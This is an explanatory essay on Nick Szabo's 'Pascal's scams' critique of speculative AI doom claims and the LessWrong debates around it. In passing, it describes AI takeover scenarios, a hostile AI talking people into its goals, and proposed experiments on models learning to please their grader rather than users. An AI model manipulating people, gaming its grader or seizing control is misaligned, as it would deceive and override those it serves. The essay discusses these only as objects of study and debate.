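# Nick Szabo's "Pascal's scams" argument against speculative AI doom claims

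## What Szabo wrote and whom he had in mind

A "Pascal's scam" is a movement or belief that, on poor evidence, encourages people to hope for or worry about a very improbable outcome with very large consequences. Nick Szabo, an American computer scientist and legal scholar, introduced the term in July 2012 in two short posts on his blog, Unenumerated. In the second post, he included among his examples the "robot apocalypse", the fear that intelligent machines will overthrow or destroy humanity. People still discuss the argument. *Pascal's Scams* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, drew 49 comments.

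Szabo is known mainly for other work. *Nick Szabo on Cypherpunks, Money and Bitcoin* (McCormack, 2019) introduced him as a cryptographer and the designer of bit gold, a scheme for digital money that preceded bitcoin. His *Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1996) developed the idea of agreements that software carries out and enforces. He had published an earlier version in *Extropy*, a magazine for people who expected technology to remake human life, so he knew the futurists firsthand. In a self-description that Marginal Revolution's *Nick Szabo’s blog* (2005) reprinted, he listed the history of institutions among his main interests and mentioned many years of work in computer network security. Both interests show in his writing about AI, where he trusted knowledge built up through long trial and error in law, markets and engineering and had little patience with speculative scenarios.

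The futurists Szabo came to criticise gathered around the Singularity Institute and the forum LessWrong. The Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked for donations to work on "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals are reliably good for people. On LessWrong, Yudkowsky and many others wrote about rationality and, often, about the danger from AI. *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), an abstract by Anna Salamon of the Institute and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, presents the case as supporters put it at the start of that year. Salamon and Bostrom wrote that broadly human-level AI may arrive this century, and that shortly afterwards a chain of events may lead to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Much of the later dispute is about how probable these developments are.

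### Expected value, the wager and the mugging

Szabo criticizes a way of reasoning that starts from a respectable idea, expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the decision theory behind the dispute, illustrates it with a fair coin toss that wins $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $4 = $1, and declining is worth $0, so someone who follows expected value takes the bet. Over many tosses this works very well, and the same rule gives people a reason to avoid casinos.

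Szabo's own example has longer odds and a bigger prize. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion:

1/1,000 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,000,000

Someone who doesn't mind risk or waiting should then put in up to nearly $1 million worth of effort. Szabo calls this reasoning "naive". When a LessWrong commenter asked who on earth values every dollar up to a billion equally, Szabo conceded that he should have mentioned marginal utility, the value of one more dollar to someone who already has many. This concession does little to weaken his argument, because he uses the sum to illustrate the reasoning he opposes, and a smaller prize would illustrate it equally well.

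Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that belief in God is the better bet even for a doubter, because the reward for believing is infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero, even one in a billion, is still infinity, which outweighs whatever finite pleasures the believer gives up. Szabo named Pascal's scams after this wager, but he thought the "large-but-finite versions" were far more pernicious these days. He gives no reason, but perhaps people are wary of an infinite reward, while pursuing a very large finite one looks like ordinary planning.

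Yudkowsky had already described a finite version of Pascal's wager on 19 October 2007, under the name "Pascal's mugging". In his example, reproduced in Alignment Forum's *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. (The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and the number is far too large to write out.) The threat is absurd, but the question is whether its probability is smaller than one over that number.

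Bostrom published a version in 2009 that is easier to calculate with. A mugger asks his victim how likely the mugger is to keep a promise, and the victim answers one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for 20 now and promises to bring 100 quadrillion tomorrow. One quadrillionth of 100 quadrillion is 100, so the expected gain is 80 after subtracting the 20. By the rule that worked well for the coin, the victim should pay, and should pay again the next day.

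Nearly everyone agrees that the victim makes a mistake somewhere. In response to Yudkowsky's version, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the more people a stranger says he can hurt, the less likely we ought to think it is that he can. If the odds shrink as fast as the stakes rise, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* points out the awkward result that we should also start out nearly certain that nobody alive today can do anything about global warming, simply because a remedy would affect so many future people.

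These puzzles assume an ideal reasoner who already has a probability and must decide what to do with it. Szabo questions where the probability came from. The victim's "one in a quadrillion", for example, was not based on any measurement. In real life, Szabo says, a low estimate almost always reflects poor evidence "rather than being a lottery with well-defined odds".

### From "The Singularity" to "Pascal's scams"

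Szabo had made the point before, in a quarrel about AI and money. In a post called "The Singularity", almost certainly from January 2011, he wrote that a number of his friends had got caught up in the movement of that name, whose followers expect smarter-than-human AI to transform the world. The comments help to date the post. In them, Szabo recommended a sceptical essay by the writer Timothy Lee on brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. People were sharing that essay in the middle of the month. Khan (2011), in *Around the Web*, linked to it on 18 January, and a reader at Futurismic (2011) was recommending Hanson's reply to it.

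Szabo granted in the post that computers help to improve computers and that growth might be very fast for a while. But he called the Singularity incoherent and basically a religious idea, and he argued that specialised programs would outcompete any general intelligence. When a reader asked why he cared, he said he mostly hadn't until the night before. He was bothered by friends who let bad analogies and vague hypotheticals take over the conversation.

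Then another reader made almost exactly Pascal's argument to Szabo. The reader wrote that an unfriendly AI could be so bad that even people who give it a really low probability should be concerned. The reader also saw no waste in the money going into the problem, since the sums were small and probably private.

Szabo answered that we should be highly suspicious of "Pascal Wager type scenarios". A probability that some people guess at 1% could almost as easily be 0.001%, or a millionth of 1%, or smaller still. With $1 billion at stake, a 1% chance is worth $10 million and a chance of a millionth of 1% is worth $10. If nobody can tell which probability is right, the calculation gives no guidance. Szabo thought that putting a number on such a probability was worse than useless.

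Szabo argued that physics permits an endless number of imaginable catastrophes whose average probability is indistinguishable from zero, so a society that paid to avert each of them would never stop paying. In his view, sceptics are not obliged to debunk invented "quasi-plausible catastrophic scenarios" or to "cough up substantial funds", and the burden of proof lies on the people asking for money. He also doubted that the Singularity Institute, or any similar organisation, could do much good in such an uncertain field.

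This is a strong reply to someone soliciting a donation, but a weaker reply to the reader's other remark, that the money wasn't Szabo's. A donor who spends her own savings on a long shot may be foolish, but she puts no burden on anyone else.

"Pascal's scams" appeared eighteen months later, on 14 July 2012. It does not mention AI, robots, the Singularity or any organisation. Szabo defines the term, works through the $1 billion calculation and gives three reasons for distrust: nobody can tell very long odds from hopeless ones, the consequences are as uncertain as the probabilities, and no affordable experiment would settle the matter.

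He then explains why there are so many of these beliefs. The closer a scenario's probability is to zero, the less evidence it needs and the more extreme the consequences people can attach to it. Real events also produce more of them, because after one improbable disaster, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, people grow paranoid about many others. A stroke of luck similarly raises their hopes for other improbable gains.

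Szabo first offers a remedy from the mathematician James Franklin and his co-authors, who warn that training in statistics can leave people short of the legal, causal and qualitative reasoning they need when data are scarce. His own, ruder advice is that people who can neither gather the missing information nor suggest a test should "stop nightmaring or daydreaming already" and stop recruiting the rest of us. He accuses them of wasting time they could spend learning what has actually happened in the world. He doesn't mention donations here; the complaint about money, and the burden of proof that goes with it, are in the 2011 comment.

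AI enters with "Pascal's scams (ii)", on 23 July, and it enters in passing. "Besides the robot apocalypse", Szabo begins, there are many other examples, often more important ones. He is careful to say that they "may be or may have been" cases of the kind. The fears on his list include:

- a financial disaster even worse than that of 2008;
- particular droughts, floods, hurricanes and tornadoes that people put down to global warming;
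- the terrorism scares after 2001, with their suitcase nuclear bombs and envelopes of white powder, and the "ticking-time bomb" as an excuse for legalising torture.

The hopes are mostly older. In the late 1970s, some young engineers dreamed of solar power satellites made from lunar materials and space colonies for the workers. In the 1980s, Eric Drexler predicted "molecular nanotechnology", self-replicating machines that could build almost anything cheaply. In the late 1990s, investors expected internet shops to replace physical ones and take over all their profits. Szabo thinks several of these ideas came from people imagining more of whatever had just happened. After the moon landings they imagined space colonies, and after the crash of 2008 they feared a bigger crash.

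That is a good observation, but the examples Szabo lists don't fit his definition well. People who bought internet shares in 1999 thought they would probably get rich, not that they had a 1 in 1,000 chance. Szabo considered that outcome improbable, but he never says whose estimate decides whether a belief is a Pascal's scam. He closes by suggesting that Pascal fads may cause most or all financial bubbles and depressions, which would stretch the term to cover nearly any excited expectation that turned out wrong.

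### What "scam" means, and who was running it

Szabo writes of an "enterprising memetic innovator" who dreams up the scam and a "carrier of such a mind-virus" who keeps asking "Yes, but what if?" Both terms come from the idea of the meme, a belief or habit that spreads from mind to mind much as a gene passes from parent to child. Neither post describes a swindler, despite the word "scam", and a carrier may be perfectly sincere. The belief spreads because people can greatly exaggerate its odds and consequences and still sound plausible when there is no evidence at hand to correct them. Szabo came closest to alleging salesmanship in 2011, when he remarked that the Singularity was a nifty concept for marketing AI research to investors who like long shots.

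By Szabo's own standards, though, a claim can be hard to check and still deserve trust. In excerpts from older essays that he posted on Unenumerated, he defends traditions that no one could feasibly derive, refute or even justify by experiment. He trusts law and custom because many people have lived by them over many lifetimes, and a prediction about a machine that does not exist has no such record.

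The word "scams" still caused trouble. *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a post that brought the argument to LessWrong, set off a long and bad-tempered discussion there. One participant brought up self-deluded people and "confidence tricksters" in connection with the Singularity Institute, which went much further than Szabo had. Another thought Szabo had made no good case for calling such beliefs scams, or for ignoring them. The post quoted the opening of "Pascal's scams" and, directly below it, Szabo's 2011 remark about coughing up funds, which may be why readers so often remember the two as a single text.

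According to *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, Szabo confirmed in the comments on his own blog that he meant the singularitarians, and included Robin Hanson among them. A commenter on the same page disagreed, saying that an anonymous reader had supplied the names. By this account, Szabo replied that he hadn't planned to name anyone, and still named no one. The two accounts are roughly consistent if the first writer took the lack of a denial as confirmation.

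There is better evidence about AI in general, because Szabo joined the LessWrong discussion himself. He wrote that one could imagine "the robot apocalypse" playing out in a near-infinity of ways, and he referred readers to his 2011 post for why he thought extreme consequences from general AI were highly unlikely. So the singularitarians were certainly among the people he had in mind, though one of their defenders immediately objected that the Institute had never asked for money on such grounds.

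It is less clear that Szabo had Hanson in mind. Hanson did not speak for the Institute, and he debated Yudkowsky at length in late 2008, and again in person in 2011, over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. He and Szabo did disagree about brain emulation. Hanson had replied to Lee's essay, and Szabo had sided with Lee. But Hanson had also proposed one of the earliest defences against Pascal's mugging, so it would be odd to accuse him of falling for it.

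## The three tests of a Pascal's scam

In the LessWrong discussion, Szabo described his three reasons for distrust as tests. He never says whether a belief has to fail all three to count as a Pascal's scam. He probably thought it didn't have to, because on Unenumerated he attributes the third failing, the lack of any affordable experiment, only to "the more pernicious beliefs".

Szabo named asteroid impact as a danger that passes the tests. As another participant in *[LINK] Nick Szabo* pointed out, asteroids of the size that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once in a hundred million years, so the chance of an impact in any one century is about 1 in a million. Szabo takes this danger seriously, although it is a thousand times less likely than the 1 in 1,000 in his example. Asteroids follow predictable orbits, so astronomers can compute the odds from data. Engineers can simulate ways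 of deflecting one and, if necessary, test them. More observation makes the odds more exact, and Szabo approved of spending most of the money on that. He objects to poor evidence, and he accepts small probabilities that good evidence supports.

### Telling small probabilities apart

Szabo's first premise is that people can't use poor evidence to tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from a chance of 1 in a billion. A chance at $1 billion could then be worth anything from $1 to $1 million. The journalist Dylan Matthews later made the same complaint about charities that work on AI risk. In a passage quoted on the blog Slate Star Codex, he doubts that anyone can tell whether such a charity cuts the odds of doom by one tiny fraction or by another with dozens more zeros after the decimal point.

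Szabo calls these "low-weight probabilities", a term he takes from James Franklin. The weight of a probability is the amount of evidence behind it. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads gives the next toss a 1 in 2 chance of heads. Someone who has never seen the coin may give the same answer, but ten heads in a row would change the second person's estimate far more than the first's. The economist John Maynard Keynes had already drawn this distinction. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) discusses a footnote in which he explained that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable".

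Szabo probably found the term in *Evaluating extreme risks in invasion ecology* (2008), which Franklin wrote with several co-authors about pests and diseases that arrive with international trade. The paper recommends an "advocacy model" like the one in the rules for banks' extreme risks, in which people can present many kinds of evidence for others to evaluate.

Franklin doesn't treat thin evidence as a reason to lose interest, and he even defends Pascal's wager. In *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, he replaces the infinite reward with a merely enormous one and still finds the wager a good bet, unless a person's honest probability for God is extremely small. He recommends that modern readers, who have many religions to choose from, investigate them. If a little more evidence could drastically change a probability, and the evidence is easy to get, it is worth collecting.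 He borrows Pascal's example of an heir who finds the deeds to his house and would be foolish not to examine them just because they might be false. Low weight alone is a reason to look for more evidence. This doesn't contradict Szabo, whose advice to stop daydreaming is for people who can't gather the missing information.

Szabo makes a mistake about how such a probability is likely to move. He writes that new evidence is as likely to multiply it by some factor X as to divide it by X, and that X is larger when the original evidence is poorer. This can't be right for a coherent probability, because today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its chance. (Anyone who expects the evidence to raise an estimate on average should raise it now.) If p is today's probability and q is the chance of the rise, then

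p = q × pX + (1 − q) × p/X

and solving for q gives

q = 1/(X + 1)

With X = 100, the chance of the rise is 1 in 101, or about 1%. Someone who starts at 1 in 100,000 and thinks a hundredfold rise and a hundredfold fall are equally likely expects to end up, on average, at about 1 in 2,000, and so should already hold that estimate.

Szabo partly corrects himself in a parenthesis, saying that human imagination and bias make a fall more likely. But a fall can be 99% likely without lowering the expected value, if the rare rises are large enough to offset the common falls.

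Wide uncertainty doesn't lower the expected value either. Suppose we know only that a probability lies between 1 in a billion and 1 in 1,000, and we spread our belief evenly over the powers of ten in between. The midpoint is 1 in a million, which is worth $1,000 when the prize is $1 billion. The average is much higher:

(1/1,000 − 1/1,000,000,000) / ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.000072

This is about 1 in 13,800, which justifies spending about $72,000. Nine-tenths of the total comes from the top of the range, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

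For the same reason, the answer depends almost entirely on the top of the range. If the top were 1 in 100,000, the same method would justify only about $1,100. An enthusiast who chooses the top can therefore largely determine the answer, and Szabo is right to be suspicious of that.

### Estimates that come out too high

Szabo can conclude that poor evidence implies a low expected value only if he also assumes that estimates based on poor evidence tend to be too high. He hints at this assumption when he mentions bias. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued for it at length a year earlier in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011).

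One of Karnofsky's examples is a website that ranks beers. Three five-star reviews may just be luck, so the site adds ten imaginary reviews at the average score of 3.66. A beer with three perfect reviews then gets a rating of about 3.97, while one with a hundred gets about 4.88. Karnofsky wants donors to do something similar with estimates of how much good an action does. They should start with a "prior", which is what they would expect of an action before seeing any particular estimate, and adjust it only as much as the estimate's reliability justifies.

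In his simplest model, the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of X arrives, with an error whose standard deviation is s. The adjusted value is

X / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 100 with an error of 10 shrinks to 100/101, or about 1. If the error is 100, the same estimate shrinks to 100/10,001, or about 0.01. When the error is as large as the estimate, which is Karnofsky's way of modelling a wild guess, bigger claims end up counting for less. A mugger who threatens more people therefore becomes less persuasive. (Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.)

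This can happen without anyone exaggerating. Honest errors fall on both sides of the truth, but an estimate that is much higher than the rest probably had an error on the high side. People who compare many options and pick the one with the best estimate will therefore tend to be disappointed, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) connects it with Karnofsky's post. The adjustment changes the asteroid estimate little because its error is small, but it would greatly reduce a guess about machines that nobody has built.

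How much the estimate shrinks depends on the prior, and defenders of charities that try to prevent human extinction made this their main reply on LessWrong in 2013. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 makes a true value of 10 more than 10²¹ times less likely than a true value of 0, so it practically rules out large benefits before any evidence comes in. Real charities vary much more than that. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the dispute, noted that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Shrinking the estimate may also count the same doubts twice, since the people who made it may already have lowered it to allow for them.

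Karnofsky answered that every model simplifies and that nobody had proposed a better one with different implications. But he agreed that his adjustment does not defeat extinction charities in general. He thought it defeats charities that rely on the size of the stakes and have no strong argument that they can make a difference. This is a sensible repair of Szabo's first test, but it makes the test much milder. A huge number with little evidence behind it should carry little weight, but specific evidence can restore some of that weight.

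### Remedies that may do harm

Szabo's second premise is that when information is poor, people easily notice the good effects of a plan and overlook the bad ones, or the other way round. The steps they take to avoid a dystopia could bring it about or make it worse.

Suppose a programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a $1 billion loss, so its expected benefit is $1 million. If it also has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an equal loss, the expected harm is $500,000, and the programme is still worth paying up to $500,000 for. But if the chance of causing the loss is 1 in 500, the expected harm is $2 million, and the programme does more harm than good even if it costs nothing. Someone who can't tell 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 500 therefore doesn't know whether to support the programme or oppose it. Raising the stakes to $1 trillion doesn't settle the question, because it multiplies the harm as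 much as the benefit. This makes the second test a better answer to Pascalian reasoning than the first.

A telescope survey can hardly make an asteroid impact more likely. Deflecting an asteroid is riskier, but people can practise before they need to. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that planetary defence has recently included tests of specific ways to avoid a collision.

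Attempts to reduce the risk from AI could themselves do harm. Karnofsky argued that the Singularity Institute's approach to Friendly AI was unnecessarily dangerous, so giving it more money might make things worse. Advocacy could also backfire indirectly, because the idea of the Singularity helps to market AI research, as Szabo had remarked. Warnings that machines may soon be far more powerful than humanity will frighten some people, but others may decide to build the machines first.

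This test counts against particular remedies, but the danger may be real even if nobody yet knows what to do about it. Doing nothing has uncertain consequences too. If a plan is as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent an equally bad one, its expected value before costs is zero. That is a reason not to fund it, but people can still keep studying the danger. It may make sense to pay first for research that separates good remedies from bad ones, much as astronomers looked for asteroids before anyone tried to deflect one.

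### Experiments that could lower the estimate

According to Szabo's third premise, believers can't propose a clear experiment that would greatly lower the probability of their scenario or the size of its consequences. The premise also holds if the only such experiments would cost far too much or couldn't be run until after the date by which the believers have decided to act. In 2012 this was a fair description of the worry about AGI, since nobody had a machine much like the one believers feared. But Szabo thought the hopes and fears raised by specialised algorithms pass all three tests, because people meet the effects of these programs a little at a time and can deal with them one by one.

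A claim that nobody can test may still be true. One participant in *[LINK] Nick Szabo* objected that Szabo's three properties are unfortunate in a threat but give no reason to ignore it. This participant preferred to spend some resources on the philosophy of such wagers, some on the most promising wager and the rest on ordinary priorities, but admitted having no good argument for that split. Szabo's demand for testability is still reasonable when someone asks for money, because donors will never learn that they should stop giving if no result could lower the estimate.

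Researchers can test some steps in the argument for an AI catastrophe without building the feared AI. One step is that training may give an AI aims its makers did not intend. For example, reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that a grader scores highly, so it might teach the model to please the grader instead of doing what people want. To test this, researchers could take versions of one model from different stages of training and teach each that its grader wants one thing and its users another. This worry would be stronger if later versions sided more with the grader, and somewhat weaker if they sided with it less or showed no trend.

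Another experiment could test a remedy by training a model to give people good advice on ethical dilemmas, then checking whether the model itself behaves better when it faces a different kind of dilemma. Researchers would have to make the training cases very different from the test cases, because a model that has practised on similar cases might score well without behaving better elsewhere.

Neither experiment would test the last part of the catastrophe argument. A model that sides with its grader is very different from one that destroys humanity, and good behaviour in fictional dilemmas doesn't show what a far more capable system would do with a real chance to take control. Szabo wanted an experiment that would *greatly* lower the probability of catastrophe, and neither of these would. A believer could always reply that the model behaved well because it was too weak to do anything else.

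But the rule used against Szabo earlier also applies to believers. A believer who would raise her estimate of the risk after a bad result must also be willing to lower it after a good one. If she says a good result wouldn't change her estimate, a bad one shouldn't either. Suppose she puts the risk at 10%, expects a bad result with 20% probability, and would raise her estimate to 20% if it happened. A good result must then lower her estimate to 7.5%, because 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 10%.

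### Endless disasters

Szabo's broadest argument is that people can imagine a "near-infinity" of disasters, whose average probability is practically zero. This is true of disasters that exclude one another, because the probabilities of a million such disasters can't add up to more than 1, so their average is at most 1 in a million.

But the average probability is a poor guide to the probability of any one disaster. One of the million could have a probability of 1 in 2, and the average would still be no higher than 1 in a million. An asteroid impact is also an imaginable disaster, and nobody estimates its probability by averaging over all of them.

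Franklin answers a similar objection to Pascal's wager, that philosophers can invent any number of gods. He thinks a decision-maker can give zero probability to a claim with no reasons in its favour, such as that there is an elephant in the next room, until somebody finds a "half-way reasonable argument" for it. He points out that risk committees at nuclear power plants can imagine endless catastrophes but still take precautions against the ones that, to their knowledge, have a real chance of happening.

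Treating a probability as zero just because it is small would be a mistake. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a man who ignores every probability of 1 in 20 or less. A friend offers him a game with a twenty-sided die, in which he wins a penny on nineteen faces and owes a ruinous sum on the twentieth. He agrees to play because, under his rule, he can't lose.

Szabo also feared that a society that paid to avert every imaginable catastrophe would never stop paying. Whether he is right depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the disasters get worse. If each scenario is ten times worse than the one before and ten times less likely, every scenario adds the same expected loss, and the total grows without limit as the list gets longer. If each is ten times worse but a hundred times less likely, the expected losses run 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 and so on, which adds up to about 1.1, nearly all of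 it from the first two scenarios.

Szabo also applied the argument to AI, because one can imagine the robot apocalypse playing out in so many ways. This is a good reason to doubt any detailed story about it, and any remedy that works only if that story comes true. But it doesn't make an AI catastrophe of some kind unlikely. If 1,000 mutually exclusive stories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming true, the chance that one of them does is 10%. Similarly, insurers know roughly how often houses burn, even though they can't say which accident will burn down a particular house.

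But the insurer has records of past fires, and there are none for AI catastrophes. An estimate of the total has to rest on what many of the stories have in common. Many of them assume a general intelligence could outdo specialised programs, but Szabo thought the specialised programs would win easily.

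## Why Szabo thought AI catastrophe improbable

Szabo's three tests don't show that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. He had a separate reason for thinking so, which he never set out in one place but spread over the 2011 post, the discussion under it and the comments he left on LessWrong in 2012 as nickLW. On LessWrong, he admitted that his main reason was partly buried in the older comments and that he needed to write a new post about it.

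### Specialists and generalists

Szabo's reason came partly from economics. Adam Smith observed that workers produce far more when each does one part of a job than when each does all of it. Szabo thought computing had developed in the same way, with machines taking over arithmetic, then the true-or-false logic of circuits, then accounting formulas, then typesetting. Each of these operations had its own period of very rapid growth, but intelligence in general did not. At the start of the twentieth century, mental arithmetic was one of the main signs of intelligence, and few people now mind that machines do it better. Szabo expected programs that were both "hyper-savant" and "hyper-idiot" to take over other kinds of thinking in the same way.

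Szabo also had an argument from computer science. Marcus Hutter described an ideal learner called AIXI, which could learn to do well in any environment that a computer program can represent. AIXI considers every program that fits its observations so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. Hutter also described a version that limits the programs' length and running time, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the length limit.

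Exponential growth soon makes an exhaustive search hopeless. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, strings of 100 bits, which is only about a dozen letters of text. A computer that checked a billion billion strings a second would need about 40,000 years to finish. If 80 of the bits were known in advance, only 2²⁰ strings, about a million, would remain, and the computer could check them almost instantly. Szabo argues that specialised programs start with this kind of information about their problem, which a fully general learner lacks.

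Szabo concluded that a general AI would lose to specialised programs both in the market and in war, and that it "would be very far from a close contest". He expected that by the time anyone built one, specialised programs would be doing nearly all the intellectual work, and the general AI would learn slowly and have little left to discover. He thought the important software threats would come from specialised programs, such as malware designed only to break security, and would arrive "one algorithm at a time", so that people could learn from each before the next.

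The weak step in Szabo's argument is from AIXI to AGI. AIXI has to handle every possible environment, but a machine only as versatile as a person could still be dangerous, and people manage without searching through 10³⁰ programs. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pressed Szabo on this in 2011, arguing that a general AI doesn't have to outdo everyone, only to earn more than it costs to run, and that the people who use specialised tools are themselves inefficient generalists. Szabo answered that people are much more general than their tools, but nothing like the AGI that singularitarians imagined. He saw people as collections of special-purpose ways of learning, which grow more specialised with school and work. But then an AI could be a collection of the same sort, and the amount of computation AIXI needs would be no obstacle to building it.

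AI researchers still debate this. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a case much like Szabo's in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem, and point out that training one model on many tasks can make it worse at some of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that such arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since any decent chess program beats him.

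Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right about people, but the objection still applies to Szabo. A machine that had every human ability and worked faster would be a formidable rival, whether or not one calls human ability "general". They also allow a large exception, since they accept that one system might match the specialists if it developed specialised parts of its own, and they mention existing models that send each query to a different part of the network.

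### Wei Dai's objections

Szabo's most persistent critic on LessWrong was Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer who had come up with ideas about digital money similar to Szabo's. Dai couldn't see why a general AI would have to compete with specialised algorithms. He argued that it could choose or invent the right one for each job, and that if it was smarter than people, it would choose better than they do.

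Szabo replied that choosing algorithms is itself a specialty. Someone who is good at choosing them for one kind of problem is often bad at it for another, so he expected a great variety of software choosers, with markets selecting among them. He thought these markets were already beyond any single person's understanding, and wrote that in that sense "the singularity already happened, and long ago".

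This argument has some force, since an engineer who knows which steel to use may have no idea which medicine to take. But Smith's workers were people of broadly similar abilities who learned different jobs. If someone builds a program that can learn most jobs, its owner can run a thousand copies and have each learn a different trade, which would bring the gains from specialisation without a thousand separate inventions.

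The essay *general intelligence*, which takes Dai's side, suggests that an AI could give itself special algorithms for writing programs. People write programs with brains that evolved for problems like evading tigers, which may be one reason they do it so badly. The essay also grants that a specialist will sometimes be unbeatable. Suppose someone picks a long random string and publishes its hash, a kind of fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A program that stores the string can return it immediately when given the hash, but no general reasoner that fits inside the universe could work it out. This task is very different from the work people do for a living.

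Dai also asked why general intelligence exists at all if specialisation is so valuable, since evolution could have filled every niche that humans occupy with a more specialised animal. His explanation was that a specialised algorithm usually outperforms a general one where it exists, but that such algorithms are often missing because they are hard for both people and evolution to invent.

A later LessWrong post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, turns this into a small model. A being's power is the product of its scores on three kinds of intelligence, so a serious weakness in any one greatly reduces it. Suppose that three designs take equal effort to build and score (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised design is the most powerful even though the formula favours balance. But if the same effort could produce (15,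 15, 15), the generalist would be the most powerful, at 3,375. Whether specialists or generalists are more powerful therefore depends on how much all-round ability a given effort produces, which nobody had figures for in 2012.

Dai thought the important question was timing. He imagined a computer running a copy of the mathematician John von Neumann's mind at ten times human speed, while people still did many jobs because nobody had invented algorithms to replace them. At the least, many people would suddenly lose their jobs, and at worst, the AI or its makers could take over the world. Szabo answered that by the time AGI arrived, it would be "extremely inferior to then-existing algorithms for any particular task", and that people would already have lost every job except those in which customers want a human being. Another participant in *[LINK] Nick Szabo* objected that this was a very detailed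 prediction to make so confidently, and that AGI might come early.

When Dai asked how confident he was, Szabo said that he was far more confident in his view than in the opposite one, but that this "isn't anywhere close to saying that I am highly confident in it". If, for example, he was 80% sure that specialised programs would always win, and the risk of catastrophe was 5% if he was wrong, the total risk would be at least 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. Yet when Dai later asked how likely AGI was to arrive before specialised algorithms had filled all its possible roles, Szabo replied that, on the evidence, this was indistinguishable from "an arbitrarily low probability". The two answers are hard to reconcile unless he thought AGI was nearly impossible for some other reason.

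Szabo had other reasons for doubt. He thought a computer would probably never be able to emulate a human brain, because evolution, unlike engineering, need not produce tidy layers that people can understand and copy. He also thought machine learning worked well only where programmers could simulate the task accurately, as they can with electronic circuits. By his count, the computer scientist John Koza had found about 20 useful inventions in about 20 years of evolving programs. These were reasonable grounds for doubt in 2011, but the second depended on the learning methods of the time.

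### Security, law and Friendly AI

One reader of the 2011 post feared that machines would replace people as engines had replaced horses. Szabo replied that horses were helpless because they owned nothing, whereas people would own the machines and could live on the income. His argument assumed that people would stay in control of what they owned, which he called a "wild card". He therefore thought computer security, especially the security of property rights, was the only real issue, and he dismissed questions about an AGI's goals as hopelessly vague.

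Szabo hoped that security against malware could become as strong as good encryption. Modern encryption relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such functions exist, a cipher based on them will defeat any attacker, however intelligent, and its owner doesn't need to know what the attacker wants.

Dai replied in a post, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012). He had once agreed with Szabo. After reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a malevolent superintelligence called the Blight spreads among civilisations, he started writing Crypto++, a free library of encryption software, partly to help people defend themselves against something like it. He changed his mind because attackers seemed to have the advantage in every field of security except cryptography. Szabo had pointed to a 2004 technical report on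 protecting Windows XP from viruses, but eight years later malware still easily infected much newer systems. Even programs designed for security, such as OpenSSH and OpenSSL, had contained flaws that let intruders in.

Dai's other reason was that nobody can define "secure" without mentioning goals. He imagined living in an impregnable fortress while a hostile AI talked him into adopting its goals with a brilliant but mistaken argument. His property would be untouched, but it would now serve the AI. A robot servant could also end up serving the AI while still believing it was working for him. Dai concluded that fully solving security would be much the same as solving Friendly AI.

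This is convincing about a complete solution, but an incomplete one may still be useful. Banks require two signatures on large payments, which prevents a good deal of theft without any theory of what clerks want. Szabo similarly suggested studying "postconditions" for software, statements that must be true when a program finishes. After a sorting program runs, for example, the list should be in order with nothing missing, and other programs could ignore the output if it wasn't. But people can't describe what they want from a superhuman adviser nearly as precisely as what they want from a sorted list.

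In his reply, Szabo also recommended studying law. He regarded it as the work of millions of clever people over more than a thousand years, tested every day against people with different values, and he thought no newly invented philosophy could match it. A lawyer in the discussion disagreed, arguing that law depends on the people who enforce it, such as police officers, and that a legislature can overturn centuries of judges' decisions with a single statute. Another participant said that civilian control of armies would be a better comparison than contract law, because the weak are easier to restrain than the strong. This seems to me the most serious objection, because a court's judgment has little effect on someone the court can't force to obey.

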